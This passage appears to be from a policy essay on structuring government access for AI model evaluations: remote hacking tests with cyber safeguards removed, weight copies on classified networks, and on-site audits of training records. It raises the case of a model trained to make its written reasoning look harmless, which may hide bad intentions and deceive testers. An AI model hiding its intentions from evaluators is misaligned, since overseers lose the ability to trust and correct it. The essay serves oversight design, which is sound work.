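Now suppose the agency wants to know whether the model can break into a company's network without human help. Nobody can settle that from a document, so testers need to run the model with its cyber safeguards removed. For most of the work, remote queries against practice networks should be enough:

- The developer keeps the weights and leaves the model's other safeguards on.
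- Each tester gets a separate account that works only from the agency's computers and expires when the test ends.
- The agency keeps the scores and a few transcripts, and deletes the rest.
- If the model finds an unknown flaw in real software, the agency tells the software's maker and keeps the details away from the ordinary test files.

The main remaining danger is that someone steals an account during those few weeks, so most of the security effort should go toward preventing that.

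Hacking tests that use a copy of a classified system as the practice network would need different handling, because sending the questions to the developer's servers could expose the system's weak points. An enclave run by a third company would be better if the model fits in one and the government allows the test material there. Otherwise the agency may need a copy of the weights on a classified network. It should then have to explain why nothing less would work, use the copy only for that test, and delete it afterwards.

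A claim about training methods needs a third arrangement. Suppose the developer claims that it never trained the model to make its written reasoning look harmless. This matters because a model trained that way might learn to hide bad intentions instead of dropping them. Questioning the model won't show whether the claim is true, since a model that hides its intentions well may look just like one with nothing to hide. Examining the weights is not much better, because they contain no reliable record of how the model was trained. The Energy Department could obtain all the weights under S. 2938 and still be unable to check the claim without the training records.

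The evidence of whether training rewarded or punished a model's written reasoning is in the developer's records and training code, which are among its most valuable trade secrets. Two or three specialists should read both on the developer's premises, search the code for any such rewards or punishments, and question the engineers who ran the training. They could take away a short signed finding and a hash of the records, which could be used to check whether the developer later produced a different version.

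A simpler option is for the agency to ask the developer for a signed yes-or-no answer. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues report that METR once accepted something similar, when OpenAI confirmed that METR's findings did not contradict OpenAI's internal results. The agency would then hold no secrets, but it would have only the developer's word. That is reasonable for a minor update but not enough for a model that might be deceiving its testers.
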